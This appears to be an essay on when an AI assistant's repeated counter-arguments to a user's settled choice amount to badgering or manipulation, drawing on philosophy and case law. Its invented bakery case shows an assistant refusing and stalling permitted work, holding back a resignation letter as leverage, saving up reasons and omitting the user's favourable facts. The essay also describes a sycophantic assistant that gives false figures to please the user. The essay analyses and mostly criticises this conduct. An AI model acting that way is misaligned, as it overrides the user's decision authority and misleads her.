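# When an AI Assistant's Repeated Counter-Argument Becomes Badgering or Manipulation

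## What counts as counter-argument, badgering and manipulation

A counter-argument is a reason an AI assistant gives against a decision the user has announced. One counter-argument is ordinary advice. If the assistant gives more after the user has replied, people start to use other words for it, usually "badgering" or "manipulation". Both words come from dealings between people, and philosophers and judges have worked hard to define where ordinary persuasion stops.

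### The bakery case

The following case is invented. Maya, an adult with a salaried job, has $60,000 in savings. The money is hers alone, and nobody else depends on her income. She has decided to quit and put the savings into a bakery, and she asks an assistant for a resignation letter. The assistant objects six times.

1. "At $6,000 a month, your savings cover ten months," it writes. Maya replies that she has weighed this. "I've decided. Please write the letter."
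2. "Ten months is not long," it answers. "By the eleventh, the $60,000 would be gone." Maya asks again for the letter.
3. "Your contract has a bonus due in three weeks if you stay," it writes. Neither of them had mentioned the bonus before. Maya says she would still rather go now.
4. It sends a list: "A chain may open nearby. Flour may get dearer. An oven may break in the first month. You may fall ill with nobody to cover." Maya had told it earlier that two cafés want to buy her bread. The list leaves the cafés out.
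5. By now it is after midnight. "I'm exhausted," Maya writes. "Can I just have the letter?" The assistant asks, "Are you sure?" and hands the letter over only when she says yes.
6. The next day she asks where small bakeries buy their flour. The answer begins, "Before you order anything, remember that your savings cover only ten months."

Readers will differ over which of these turns, if any, went too far. Some of that disagreement is about the words.

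### Persuasion, coercion and the pressure between them

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, counts persuasion, manipulation, coercion and physical force as forms of power, because each can get a person to do something she would not otherwise have done. They differ in how they do it.

Rational persuasion is trying to change someone's mind only by offering reasons the speaker thinks are good. The speaker may be mistaken, so an assistant that got Maya's monthly costs wrong could still be persuading rationally if it gave the best figure it had. For software, "thinks are good" has to mean roughly that the information available to the system supports the reason, and that the reason wasn't included merely because alarming numbers persuade people.

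Coercion is at the other end. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The standard example is the robber's "your money or your life". A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she does not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she does, so telling them apart requires a baseline for comparison. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still dominates the subject, distinguished two baselines, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen, which can give different answers about whether a proposal is a threat or an offer.

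The baseline matters even for a small request like a letter. Suppose an assistant told Maya, "I'll write it once you have read my case against it." If assistants ordinarily write such letters on request, the assistant is proposing to leave her worse off than usual unless she reads its case, so the statement is a threat in form. But the harm is slight, because she can write the letter herself in ten minutes, and few people would call it coercion. An assistant that also controlled her bank transfers could make more serious threats.

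Most of the difficulty lies between giving reasons and using force. Pressure makes refusal unpleasant or tiring without giving a further reason to agree. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) cites an example from a history of informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is intimidated and takes it, unconvinced, to stay on good terms. The doctor has not forced him or given him a medical reason.

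Courts have had to decide when persuasion becomes improper pressure. Justice Fleming (1966), in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, wrote for a California appeal court about a case that also concerned a resignation letter. Police had arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity, which a court dismissed the following month. Odorizzi alleged that he had gone forty hours without sleep when the superintendent and his principal came to his apartment. He signed the letter after they told him that there was no time to consult a lawyer, and that unless he resigned at once the district would dismiss him and publicize the arrest.

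Fleming found no duress in Odorizzi's allegations, because starting dismissal proceedings was the officials' legal right and even their duty. He found no adequate claim of fraud either. But the allegations did support a claim of undue influence, which he described as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". Undue influence requires a susceptible person as well as excessive pressure. The court decided only that the allegations, if true, would make a case.

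The opinion is useful here for its detail about manner. Fleming gave seven signs that tend to mark overpersuasion:

- an unusual or inappropriate time for the discussion
- an unusual place for concluding the business
- insistence on finishing at once
- heavy emphasis on the dangers of delay
- several persuaders working on one person
- no advisers on that person's side
- claims that there is no time to find any

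No single sign is conclusive, but several together may be. Fleming also imagined the same officials giving Odorizzi much the same information in an office during business hours, and leaving him free to get advice and think it over overnight. He thought it extremely unlikely that anyone could then have complained of excessive pressure.

Some of this applies awkwardly to Maya. The officials hurried a man into resigning, whereas the assistant slows Maya down, so the signs that concern haste mostly don't apply. Others fit better. One precedent Fleming cited concerned a hospital patient, in a cast and in pain, who signed away her injury claims after two hours of persuasion because she wanted the interview to end. But Fleming was asking when the law should undo an agreement, and much real pressure falls short of that high bar. A shopper who regrets an impulsive purchase, for example, can't get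 it undone in court by blaming the saleswoman's wiles.

### Badgering

The Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary defines *badger* as putting pressure on somebody by repeatedly asking them questions or asking them to do something. This sense comes from badger-baiting, a sport in which dogs dragged badgers from their burrows and killed them. Merriam-Webster defines the verb as "to harass or annoy persistently", and its note on synonyms groups the word with "hound" and "heckle" as harassment "by efforts to break down".

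Neither definition requires the badgerer to be wrong. A daughter who keeps asking her father to let her join a club may have an excellent case. Questions count as much as arguments do. "Are you sure?" gives no reason, but it can have some of the effect of one.

Badgering needs a narrower definition for an AI assistant, or every second objection would count. Here it means continuing to argue or ask after the person has heard the case and made clear that they don't want more. A first objection therefore cannot be badgering, even if the user doesn't want it. It is harder to judge whether the user has made clear that they want no more, because people seldom say so directly. "Please write the letter" is a weaker signal than "stop arguing with me", and a weary "fine, yes" may not be a signal at all.

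Badgering does not have to succeed to count as badgering. According to Kiener, most theorists think coercion requires the victim to give in, but ordinary usage of "badger" is looser. The examples in the Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary include someone who finally badgered a friend into coming along, but also reporters who constantly badger a woman about her private life, with no hint that she ever answers. An assistant could badger Maya for a week without changing her decision.

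### Manipulation

Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and that people usually consider wrong. Without the last condition, the definition would be too broad. For example, dressing well for an interview influences the interviewer by something other than reasons, but it seems odd to call that manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses an example that resembles the assistant's situation. Irving has given Tonya his reasons for changing her plans, without success. The entry lists ten tactics he could still try short of force. For example, he could exaggerate the advantages of his option and play down those of hers, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, sulk, or nag her continually. The entry acknowledges that some readers won't consider every tactic manipulative, and that making Tonya feel guilty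 may not be manipulative if her plan is seriously immoral.

What all ten have in common is disputed, and the answer determines whether badgering is a kind of manipulation or a separate fault.

Noggle distinguishes psychological manipulation, which changes a person's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes their circumstances. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, a man named Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower and makes a scene. Police talk him down and bring him back, and the clinic takes him in overnight. Smith manipulated the police psychologically, by making them believe he was a suicide risk, and the officer situationally, by making it impractical to refuse. An assistant could do either to Maya, because its words can affect her state of mind and its control over the letter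 can change what she has to do to get it.

### Whose decision it is

Decision authority is a person's right to decide a matter, whether or not the choice is wise. Maya has it over her job and her savings, even if the bakery is a terrible idea. A friend can tell her the idea is terrible and still leave the decision with her, but an assistant that wrote a request for unpaid leave instead of the resignation, without telling her, would take the decision away.

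Almost any private choice affects other people a little. Maya's employer has to find a replacement, and her friends will hear a lot about her plans, but this does not give them a share in the decision. A choice stops being the user's alone when it exposes particular people to a definite harm they have not agreed to risk, or when it breaks a duty the user already owes. This would be the case if half of the $60,000 belonged to a husband who knew nothing of the plan, or if Maya owed the money in child support. A business partner who had read the accounts and invested his own money would be different, because he has accepted the risk. If she meant to sell bread containing nuts without listing them on the label, she would endanger her customers, and her authority over her own business would not justify that.

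A decision is settled when the user states it after hearing the objection to it. Maya's opening message announced a decision but did not settle it, because the assistant had not yet objected. Her reply in turn 1 settled the question of the ten months, but not how she would view the bonus, which had not come up.

That is why it matters so much whether a reason is new, meaning a relevant fact or argument that the user has not yet been given. Changing "ten months" to "gone by the eleventh" only rewords the same reason. But suppose the assistant learned that the shop's rent was far above Maya's estimate, so that the true cost was $10,000 a month and the savings would last six months. The worry would be the same, but the fact would be new and could well change her mind. Sometimes the user already knows a fact that is new to the conversation. Maya signed the contract containing the bonus clause,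 so she may have known the date. The assistant has only the conversation to go on, so it can reasonably treat the bonus as new until she tells it otherwise.

Relevance also matters. Maya might not know that a famous bakery on another continent closed last week, but she would learn almost nothing about her own bakery from that news.

### Objecting, declining and persisting

Voicing disagreement means telling the user that the plan looks mistaken, and why. Declining to help means not producing what she asked for. Continuing to argue means returning to the objection after she has answered it. People probably confuse these because they often occur together, but any one can happen without the others. The assistant could tell Maya that ten months is short and write the letter in the same reply. It could decline without arguing, as a system that a firm had set up for bookkeeping questions might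 do with any letter. Or it could write the letter immediately and then mention the ten months in every conversation until spring.

Objection, refusal and persistence also affect her differently. An objection takes a few seconds to read. A refusal denies her the assistant's help, but the decision to resign stays hers as long as she can write the letter or get it elsewhere. That is easy with a resignation letter, but harder for someone who depends on the assistant to write in a language she barely knows. Persistence takes up her attention each time the assistant repeats its objection.

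An assistant can also use a refusal to keep arguing. If it tells Maya plainly that it will not write the letter, she can write it herself. If it repeats its objections while suggesting it may still write the letter, it is using the letter as leverage, which is pressure in the sense above. For the first few minutes the two may look identical to Maya, because she has no letter in either case.

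## The case for continuing to argue after a user disagrees

There is a serious case for continuing to argue with Maya even if she never changes her mind, though each repeated objection takes some of her attention and she never asked for a debate. Its defenders hold that giving a person reasons treats her as someone who can think, and that going quiet when she disagrees can be a way of dismissing her.

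### Silence as paternalism

*The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026), a doctoral dissertation in philosophy at the University of Washington, begins with a conversation in a diner. David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, gets talking to Rebecca, a waitress. She is five months pregnant and plans to decline all vaccines for her child because she thinks the government has falsified the science to control people. David's lecture covers the evidence against this, but he keeps it to himself because he thinks she is incapable of weighing it and that arguing would be pointless.

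Galley calls this paternalism, though many people would call it tact. The word is surprising because paternalism usually means interfering with someone for her own good. David doesn't interfere, and he isn't staying quiet for Rebecca's good.

Galley draws on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin to show that doing nothing can be paternalistic. In one of Shiffrin's examples, a woman refuses to help a man with a carpentry project because she thinks he relies on others too much and would benefit from working alone. Shiffrin would see no paternalism if the woman told him so and persuaded him to do it himself, but by simply refusing for that reason, she puts her judgment in place of his on something that is his to judge. Shiffrin also argues that paternalism need not aim at the other person's welfare. For example, a colleague who takes over a man's question at a talk because she thinks she can put it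 better takes control of something that belongs to him.

From this Galley derives three conditions. A person, A, treats another, B, paternalistically when:

1. A distrusts B's capacity to engage sufficiently with A's arguments or reasons.
2. A therefore avoids trying to persuade B.
3. A does this because he assumes that his own judgment of B's competence in moral matters is superior.

The last condition concerns who decides whether B can reason about the matter. David has decided this for Rebecca without letting her show how she would assess his evidence.

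Galley accepts the objection that arguing with someone also reveals distrust, because nobody tries to correct a person they think is right. He answers it by separating distrust of a person's will from distrust of her judgment. His example is a family that stages an intervention for Tim, an alcoholic. They doubt that Tim will look after himself if left alone, but they expect him to recognise, once they have spoken, that the drinking is harming him. If they stayed at home because they thought he could never see this, they would have given up on his judgment as well. So Galley asks David to trust Rebecca to a limited extent, by attributing her belief to an error, such as relying on disreputable sources, rather than to an incapacity.

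The obligation Galley defends is prima facie, so other considerations can override it. It also forbids only silence that comes from distrust, so he allows many exceptions. David may want to drink his coffee in peace. Simon, who trusts climate science but has never studied it, may leave his friend Natalia unconvinced because he doubts his ability to explain it. A shy person need not challenge strangers. Someone may judge that two worldviews are too far apart for argument to bridge, as long as this isn't a polite way of calling the other side confused. And nobody has to enter sympathetically into views hostile to their deepest commitments if doing so would cause them psychological harm.

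Galley adds an exception for the listener's sake. If the diner is crowded and Rebecca has six tables to serve, David does nothing wrong by leaving her alone. Even in an empty diner, he may owe it to her not to argue while she is at work.

If Galley is right, an assistant has fewer good excuses for silence than David does, because most of these excuses belong to the persuader. An assistant isn't shy or busy with something else, and it often has the evidence available. But the exception for the listener still applies, since a user typing after midnight may be too tired for an argument, just as a waitress serving six tables is too busy for one.

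It is less clear that the argument covers Maya's bakery plan. Galley limits the David and Rebecca paper to moral and political views. A second paper extends his account of persuasion to "identity-constituting" beliefs, which include beliefs about careers and so clearly cover Maya's plan, but he is more cautious there. He describes Agnes, who wants her daughter Olivia to understand the case for veganism but considers Olivia's counter-arguments a waste of time. Agnes gives reasons, but with what Galley calls an "authoritative air", because she expects Olivia to listen and won't listen in return. He makes the same point against the philosopher George Tsai, who argues that even good reasons can be paternalistic. Galley's view therefore supports an assistant that keeps arguing only if it also takes Maya's answers seriously.

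An assistant may have no attitude toward Maya, so it is odd to say that it distrusts her, but its designers can distrust users. A company that trained its assistant to drop every objection because it thought users couldn't cope with disagreement would be taking David's view of all its customers.

### Addressing a person as a user of reasons

Galley relies heavily on Rini's *Abortion, Ultrasound, and Moral Persuasion* (2018), which explains why the method of changing someone's mind matters as well as the result. In one example, Alana and Bradley have had poor service at a restaurant, and Bradley doesn't want to leave a tip. Alana could threaten him with a pistol under the table, merely report that she thinks people should tip, or explain that waiters' pay assumes tips and that the kitchen may have made the mistakes. Only the explanation is moral persuasion as Rini defines it, an attempt to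 change someone's view on a moral matter by sincerely giving reasons.

In Rini's example, Alana wants to convince Bradley that he should tip the waiter. Rini writes that persuasion appeals to Bradley "as a user of reasons", while a threat relies only on his wish not to get shot. If Bradley miscounts his coins and leaves a decent tip by accident, the waiter has his money, but Alana hasn't got what she wanted, since Bradley still thinks he was right to leave nothing.

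Rini thinks this kind of exchange is valuable even when it convinces no one, because each person treats the other as having some authority about what there is reason to do. She argues that the listener is obliged in return to be open to persuasion, which requires engaging with the reasons but not accepting them. Bradley is open if he asks why waiters should be different from everyone else whose pay depends on performance. He is much less clearly open if he grumbles "fine, if it will make you happy" and throws some cash on the table, because he is then responding as if Alana were pressuring him.

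Rini tests the theory on the hardest case she can find, a woman seeking an abortion. Rini thinks abortion is permissible and opposes laws that force women to view ultrasound images, but she argues that a woman's right to the final say does not mean that nobody else may have any say. This is probably her most useful point for the bakery case. Maya's decision authority gives her the final say on resigning, and an objection does not take that away.

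Rini also limits what the listener owes. As with charity, a person can fulfil the obligation without responding to every request. Bradley may decline because he and Alana argue constantly and he is too tired tonight. A listener may also decline when she can't tell whether someone is offering reasons or applying pressure, and she owes very little to a fanatic who would never consider her reasons.

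Rini's account fits moral disagreement better than it fits Maya's choice. For Rini, a moral reason applies to anyone in the situation and normally overrides preference. She contrasts this with two people choosing between chicken and fish, who each want the dish they prefer. Quitting a job to open a bakery falls between a moral question and a matter of taste. The assistant can be right or wrong about how long $60,000 will last, but there is no correct amount of security that everyone should give up for a bakery.

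Deliberative democrats, political theorists who think laws gain legitimacy from public argument, make a similar claim about citizens. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, two of the best known, hold roughly that people who disagree about a law owe one another reasons the other side could accept, and that mutual respect calls for this even when neither side is likely to give way. Their argument depends largely on the fact that the law will bind the losers too. Maya's resignation imposes no rule on anyone, so she owes the assistant no justification for it. But if the assistant is going to influence her, it should still do so with reasons she can examine and reject.

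### Informed refusal

Doctors have a legal duty that rests on similar ideas. They must explain the risks of a treatment before a patient agrees to it (informed consent), and the risks of going without it if the patient refuses (informed refusal).

The leading case is the California Supreme Court's judgment in *Truman v. Thomas* (1980). Dr. Thomas, a family doctor, urged Mrs. Truman to have a Pap smear, a screening test for cervical cancer. She declined or put it off, saying she couldn't afford it, and when he offered to defer payment she replied that she wanted to pay cash. Thomas never explained what the test was for, because he believed any intelligent woman of childbearing age knew. Mrs. Truman died of cervical cancer in July 1970. Expert witnesses testified that the disease is often curable if detected early.

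Her children sued. The trial judge refused to tell the jury about a duty to disclose the risks of refusing a test, and the jury found for Thomas. The Supreme Court disagreed with the judge and held that Thomas had a duty to give her the material information, though the court was sharply divided, as a later California court noted in *Scalere v. Stenson* (1989).

The state's model jury instruction *CACI No. 535. Risks of Nontreatment* quotes the rule from the 1980 judgment that a doctor who recommends a risky test or treatment should always tell the patient what could happen if she turns it down. The court extended this duty to the Pap smear, which carried no risk, reasoning that a patient can't make an informed choice to decline a test without knowing the risks of going without it.

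According to Quimbee's *Truman v. Thomas*, a case brief for law students, Thomas testified that he had regularly told her she needed the test. But he repeated his recommendation without giving the fact most likely to change her mind. One clear sentence about cancer would have informed her better than repeated reminders.

The duty is to explain, and it leaves the patient free to refuse once she knows the risks. The court imposed it because patients usually know much less medicine than their doctors and because a sane adult has the right to control what happens to her own body. Both reasons apply only loosely to Maya. The assistant may know more than she does about employment contracts, but she knows more about her own finances and how much she wants to leave. The legal duty also depends on the doctor proposing treatment, and in the *Scalere* case the court found no duty to disclose because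 the doctor had not proposed any after surgery. Doctors have not been required to warn patients about everything, and it would be strange to require that of an assistant Maya has asked to write a letter. But when the assistant knows of a serious consequence that Maya probably doesn't, the comparison is a good reason to mention it.

### Too little influence

An assistant that never objected would use none of the tactics on most lists of manipulation, but it could still be at fault. Baron (2003), in *Manipulativeness*, follows Aristotle in treating a virtue as a mean between two vices. If being manipulative is the vice of trying too hard to influence people, there should be an opposite vice of trying too little. Her examples, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are failing to offer advice that might help and failing to try to stop someone from doing something very dangerous,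 such as driving home drunk from one's house.

The example of the drunk guest tells us very little about how long to argue with Maya, who is sober and whose plan mainly endangers her own savings. It is persuasive because nearly everyone would blame a host who said "it's your choice" and waved the guest off. But alcohol has impaired the guest's judgment, and he may kill somebody within the hour. Giving up after one good argument would be doing far too little, and many people would think it right to take his keys. Baron's other example, failing to offer advice that might help, is a better guide. She describes the virtue in terms of whom one tries to influence, how, how far, when and for what purposes, and no fixed number of objections follows from that.

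### New reasons and repeated ones

None of this gives the assistant general permission to keep arguing, because Galley's complaint is about a man who never tries to persuade. Once the assistant has given Maya a reason and she has said she weighed it, stopping takes her at her word and doesn't imply that she can't think. Repeating the reason is closer to an insult, because it suggests that her answer was untrue or that she weighed the reason badly. She may accept every figure and still want the bakery more than safety.

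The best defence of repetition is that people often say they have considered something they have only heard. Rini imagines Alana repeating her reasons and asking Bradley why he thinks they are mistaken, and notes that his response would show a good deal about whether he had taken them seriously. A second attempt can therefore check whether someone has considered an argument. Dr. Thomas took Mrs. Truman's understanding for granted, and he may well have been wrong, but he had never given her the information, whereas the assistant had already given Maya its figure. Without some sign that she has misunderstood it, repeating the argument is hard to distinguish from refusing to accept her answer.

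Sometimes there is such a sign. Suppose Maya had replied, "Ten months is fine, the shop will be making money in a year." She would have two months with nothing to live on, and she seems not to have noticed. Pointing this out repeats the same figure, but it corrects a mistake in her reasoning. The assistant would also have good reason to return to the subject if she argued back, as Bradley does when he asks what is special about waiters. Someone who asks a question wants an answer, even if it repeats some of what was already said.

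In turn 3 of the bakery case, the assistant does give a new reason when it brings up the bonus. Maya has already asked for the letter twice, which counts against raising anything further, but the bonus bears directly on when she should resign, and she can check it in her contract. If the assistant kept quiet because she seemed too set on leaving to listen, it would make David's mistake. Losing the bonus is also the kind of consequence informed refusal is concerned with. One mention is justified, but when she says she would still rather go now, she has settled that question as well.

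The way the assistant raised the bonus is harder to defend. It could have mentioned the bonus in its first message, or in the same reply as the finished letter. An assistant that saves up true reasons and gives one after each refusal can always claim that the next one is new. The argument from respect also doesn't justify holding back the letter in the meantime. David could have shown Rebecca his evidence without withholding anything she needed from him.

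Turn 2 fails because "gone by the eleventh" only rewords the ten months, and Maya had given no sign of misunderstanding them. A second message explaining the figure would be defensible if people commonly misread it, as they do the annual rate on a loan, but most adults know what it means for money to last ten months. Repetition might still get her to give in, but Rini's persuader is not trying to get an agreement like Bradley's grumbling tip.

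### What giving in too early costs the user

An assistant that avoided badgering by agreeing with whatever the user said next would harm the user in a different way. Imagine that Maya had answered the first objection with "No, the money will last fifteen months." That would be true only if she spent $4,000 a month instead of $6,000. If she explains that she is moving somewhere cheaper, which will cut her costs to $4,000, the assistant should change its estimate because she has given it a reason to. If she merely insists, the money will still run out after ten months. An assistant that replies "You're right, fifteen" gives her a false figure, and she may sign a lease because of it.

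She also loses a way of testing her plan. People often push back against an adviser to find out how serious an objection is. If the assistant drops every objection as soon as she disputes it, it will drop the good ones too. She will then learn nothing from its agreement, because it would have agreed whether the bakery was a reasonable gamble or a hopeless one. She may even leave the conversation more confident than before, thinking she won the argument because the assistant stopped defending its objections.

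The assistant can leave the decision about resigning to Maya and still stand by its arithmetic. It can write the resignation letter as soon as she asks for it, and if she asks next week how long her savings will last, it can still tell her ten months.

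## The case that even sound arguments can be disrespectful

An assistant can get its arithmetic right and still treat Maya badly in how it uses the result. Many philosophers would resist this idea, because they explain what is wrong with threats and tricks by contrasting them with giving reasons. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, finds a version of this contrast in John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century defender of individual liberty. Some of Mill's remarks rule out compelling or controlling people but permit reasoning with them, persuading them and even entreating them. By that standard, an assistant that had already handed over the resignation letter could beg Maya every day to reconsider.

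George Tsai argued in a 2014 article, *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, that one person can offer another good reasons, without lying or threatening, and still treat her paternalistically.

### Peter and Claire

In Tsai's main example, which Galley quotes at length, a woman named Claire has just won places at several law schools and philosophy PhD programs. Her father, Peter, thinks philosophy would be a serious mistake. He doubts that she will consider everything she should, and he is not open to hearing that he is wrong. That same evening, though Claire has another month to decide, he gives her a mass of information about both professions, including income statistics, placement data and women's accounts of working in them. He makes it clear that he wants her to choose law.

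Tsai thinks Peter has treated Claire paternalistically even if every figure is accurate. He gives three conditions that are together enough to make persuasion paternalistic:

1. The persuader acts from distrust of the other person's capacity to gather and weigh evidence in a way that serves her own well-being.
2. The persuader conveys this distrust to her, directly or indirectly.
3. The persuader intrudes on her deliberation and so prevents the independent engagement with reasons that a self-determined decision requires.

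Peter meets the first condition because he expects Claire to go wrong through poor information and bad reasoning, which is a harsher judgment than thinking she might pick the wrong career. He meets the second mainly through his timing. The same statistics would have helped if Claire had asked him for salary figures three weeks later. By giving them to her on the first evening, he shows her that he doesn't expect her to look them up.

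The third condition is harder to accept, because it is not obvious how information could prevent anyone from thinking. Tsai means questions he calls eudemonistic, such as what sort of life you want to lead. He thinks people need some room, at least at first, to work these out for themselves, and that without it a decision can be less their own.

An obvious reply is that Peter's statistics don't stop Claire from spending her remaining month on her own thoughts. Most people find out what they want partly by talking to others. Galley notes that the philosopher Daniela Dover examined and ultimately rejected the idea that influence over personal matters calls for special scrutiny. "Preventing" does seem too strong a word for what Peter does. But the complaint about timing still has some merit, because once Claire knows her father's verdict and has his evidence, she can't find out what she would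 have concluded without them.

The same list of risks from an assistant can be more or less intrusive depending on when it arrives. A user who writes "I'm starting to wonder whether I should leave my job" is in roughly Claire's position. If the assistant answers with thirty reasons to stay, it has framed the question before she has said what she wants from a job. Maya has already made up her mind when she comes to the assistant, so the objection in turn 1 cannot pre-empt her thinking the way Peter's evening does. She is more likely to object that the assistant doubts she thought about the decision at all.

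### How the reasons arrive, and from whom

Tsai also thinks that presentation can determine whether persuasion is acceptable. A persuader who hedges, or who admits before giving a reason that the listener may already know it, acknowledges that the decision is the listener's. Peter does neither, and he presents his evidence with such certainty that Claire has little to do but agree.

An assistant could imitate this easily, perhaps too easily. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, observes that phrases like "this is just my opinion" are often hollow. If an assistant opened each of six objections with "It's entirely your choice, but," Maya would soon stop reading the phrase as a concession. Writing the letter would show more convincingly that the assistant accepts her choice.

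The speaker's relationship to the listener also matters. In a later chapter, *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai points out that a question about someone's health may be kind from a friend but creepy from an acquaintance. Friends and partners have let each other see their weaknesses and expect to guide each other, so when one says "you're about to do something silly," the other often doesn't take it as an insult. Tsai thinks there are limits even in close relationships. Young adults, for example, can experience their parents' efforts to help as a threat to their independence.

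Some users confide in an assistant as they would in a friend. Maya might tell it about fears she has kept from her sister. It would then know some of what a friend knows, but Tsai denies that knowledge alone explains what friends are permitted to do. He stresses mutual trust and vulnerability, and Maya does not look after the assistant in any comparable way. If it justified a fifth objection by saying "as someone who cares about you," it would be claiming a permission that normally comes from friendship, without that relationship.

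### When the user says "stop"

Davis (2017), in *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion is not always respectful but disagrees about why the bad cases are wrong. He argues that they are wrong because they are contrary to the person's will, not because they undermine the value of her life.

This view belongs to the family of "rational will" accounts of paternalism that Cholbi describes. On these accounts, the paternalist disregards a person's rational will and in effect replaces her judgment about which ends to pursue, or how to pursue them, with his own. In the bakery case, running a bakery is one of Maya's ends, and resigning before the bonus is part of how she means to pursue it. An assistant can give her a reason that bears on either without replacing her judgment, as long as it then acts on her answer.

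Davis's amendment matters most after a user has asked the assistant to stop. Applying Tsai's conditions requires knowing whether the persuader distrusted Maya and whether she was still deliberating. Once she has decided, there is less deliberation to disturb, so the third condition becomes harder to meet just as the arguing becomes more annoying. This problem does not arise if the wrong lies in acting against her will. When Maya writes "stop arguing with me," another argument goes against her will even if it is brief and kindly meant, and even if she would be better off for hearing it.

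The same principle also permits some things that would otherwise look disrespectful. Suppose Maya had begun, "Try to talk me out of this, and don't give up easily." The assistant would then be following her wishes if it raised a second and third objection. She could still withdraw the invitation at any point.

The principle's implications are less clear when Maya has said nothing so direct. If she says "I've decided. Please write the letter," she wants the letter. She probably also wants to hear no more about the ten months, but some people say "I've decided" while hoping that someone will ask them about it. It is also unclear how much a "stop" covers. Maya may want to hear nothing more about money and also want the bakery to survive. If the assistant then learned that her rent would be far above her estimate, keeping quiet would respect the first wish but could defeat the second. Her "stop"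 is plainly a reason not to reword the old objection, but it is weaker evidence of whether she wants to hear a fact she didn't know about when she said it.

### Beliefs that people have personal reasons to keep

Marshall's argument is about changing people's beliefs, especially their political ones. It relies on two kinds of respect drawn from Kant. Rationality respect means treating people as fellow reasoners by offering them reasons, pointing out their errors and being open to learning from them. Agency respect means not interfering with what they are trying to do, including in their own minds. Marshall imagines spending weekends watching kitten videos to avoid housework while pretending to admire their artistic merit. It would still be disrespectful for someone else to interrupt without a good reason.

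The argument applies to beliefs that have "commanding personal value" and are connected to "epistemic esteem." A belief has commanding personal value if a person maintains it largely for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Marshall borrows an example from Dan Kahan, who studies how group loyalties affect the way people judge evidence. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but she could lose friends she depends on if she disagreed with them, so she has a practical reason to keep the opinion they share. A belief is connected to epistemic esteem if the person or those around her see it as a sign that she reasons well. In Marshall's example, an expert on Kant would find "you don't know what you're talking about" more painful in a conversation about Kant than in one about baking.

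If a belief has both features, Marshall thinks a persuader has three options, and each is disrespectful in its own way:

- The persuader can ignore the personal value of the belief, which is insensitive. It is no defence that the person could find new friends with better opinions. Marshall compares this to throwing out the cardamom someone was about to put in her soup, on the grounds that she could make a tasty soup without it.
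- The persuader can mention the personal value openly, which is uncivil. Few people would take it well if someone told them that they cared about climate change mainly to keep in with their intellectual friends.
- The persuader can take the personal value into account without saying so, which is manipulative. Marshall's example is a technique that the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested with door-to-door canvassers. The canvassers listened without judging and exchanged personal stories with voters for about ten minutes, which produced small but lasting reductions in negative attitudes towards transgender people and undocumented immigrants. Marshall accepts that such results may justify the method, but objects that the canvassers have to appear open-minded when they are not, and don't reveal that they have trained in a technique for lowering resistance.

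Admitting to the same weakness doesn't solve the problem of incivility. If a persuader says "I hold my view for personal reasons too" and means it, Marshall doubts that the persuader can go on arguing for that view in good faith. If the persuader doesn't mean it, he is deceiving the other person.

Marshall claims only that such persuasion is prima facie disrespectful, so other considerations can defeat the presumption against it. Some, such as fully informed consent, may remove the disrespect. Others only outweigh it, and the persuader may still owe an apology. Marshall imagines a cousin with white supremacist views who is about to drive to a convention and invites his liberal relative to try to stop him. Hiding the cousin's keys might be justified, but the relative might still have to apologise. Marshall calls himself "pro-persuasion" and thinks persuasion is sometimes obligatory.

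The argument also depends on psychological claims that Marshall treats as assumptions. He cites supporting studies but warns that many social science findings have failed to replicate and that personal reasons may often turn out to be weak. He extends the argument beyond politics to certain religious disputes and to quarrels between schools of thought in an academic subject, but he doesn't discuss career decisions.

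Some of Maya's beliefs could still have both features. Suppose she has told everyone that the bakery will pay for itself within a year, her friends admire her business sense, and the thought of the bakery gets her through each week at the office. An assistant that attacked the forecast as if it were only a number would be insensitive. If it told her she believed the forecast because she hated her job, it would be uncivil. And if it detected that motive and steered her with warm stories about people who were happier because they had waited, it would be manipulative in Marshall's sense.

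But most of what the assistant says to Maya is not like this. Her monthly costs are unlikely to be part of who she thinks she is, so correcting her about them shows little disrespect. She also never denies that the money will last ten months. She may accept everything the assistant believes about her savings and still resign. In that case, the assistant is arguing against her choice, and there may be no belief for it to correct.

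Marshall's advice to persuaders who face the trilemma is easier to apply to Maya's case. Marshall suggests aiming lower, for instance by trying to convince a climate sceptic only that there are some reasons to believe in the climate crisis. An assistant could likewise try to make sure that Maya has allowed for a slow first winter, without trying to show that the whole plan is a mistake. Marshall also thinks it more respectful to say "neither of us is going to budge" than "you're not going to budge." An assistant could put the disagreement on equal terms by writing, "We see this differently. Here is the letter."

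### Reasons with no room for a reply

Galley accepts that persuaders can be disrespectful but denies that giving reasons is what makes them so. His second paper answers Terry Price, who has written about the ethics of leadership and influence. Price worries that a persuader, unlike a good teacher, is trying to get people to accept a particular conclusion, and that people may simply defer to the persuader.

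Galley uses two versions of the story about Agnes and her daughter Olivia to separate two things Price might be describing. In the version he calls blunt deference, Agnes presents a great deal of scientific evidence but doubts that Olivia will see why it rules out animal products altogether, and doesn't much mind as long as Olivia agrees. Galley says this is not rational persuasion, because a rational persuader wants the other person to understand how the reasons support the conclusion. He draws on the philosopher Sarah McGrath's distinction between opaque and transparent evidence. A student who reasons that a test wouldn't ask for the proof of a false statement has opaque evidence, because the student has reason to think the statement is true but no idea why it is. A proof would be transparent because it would show why.

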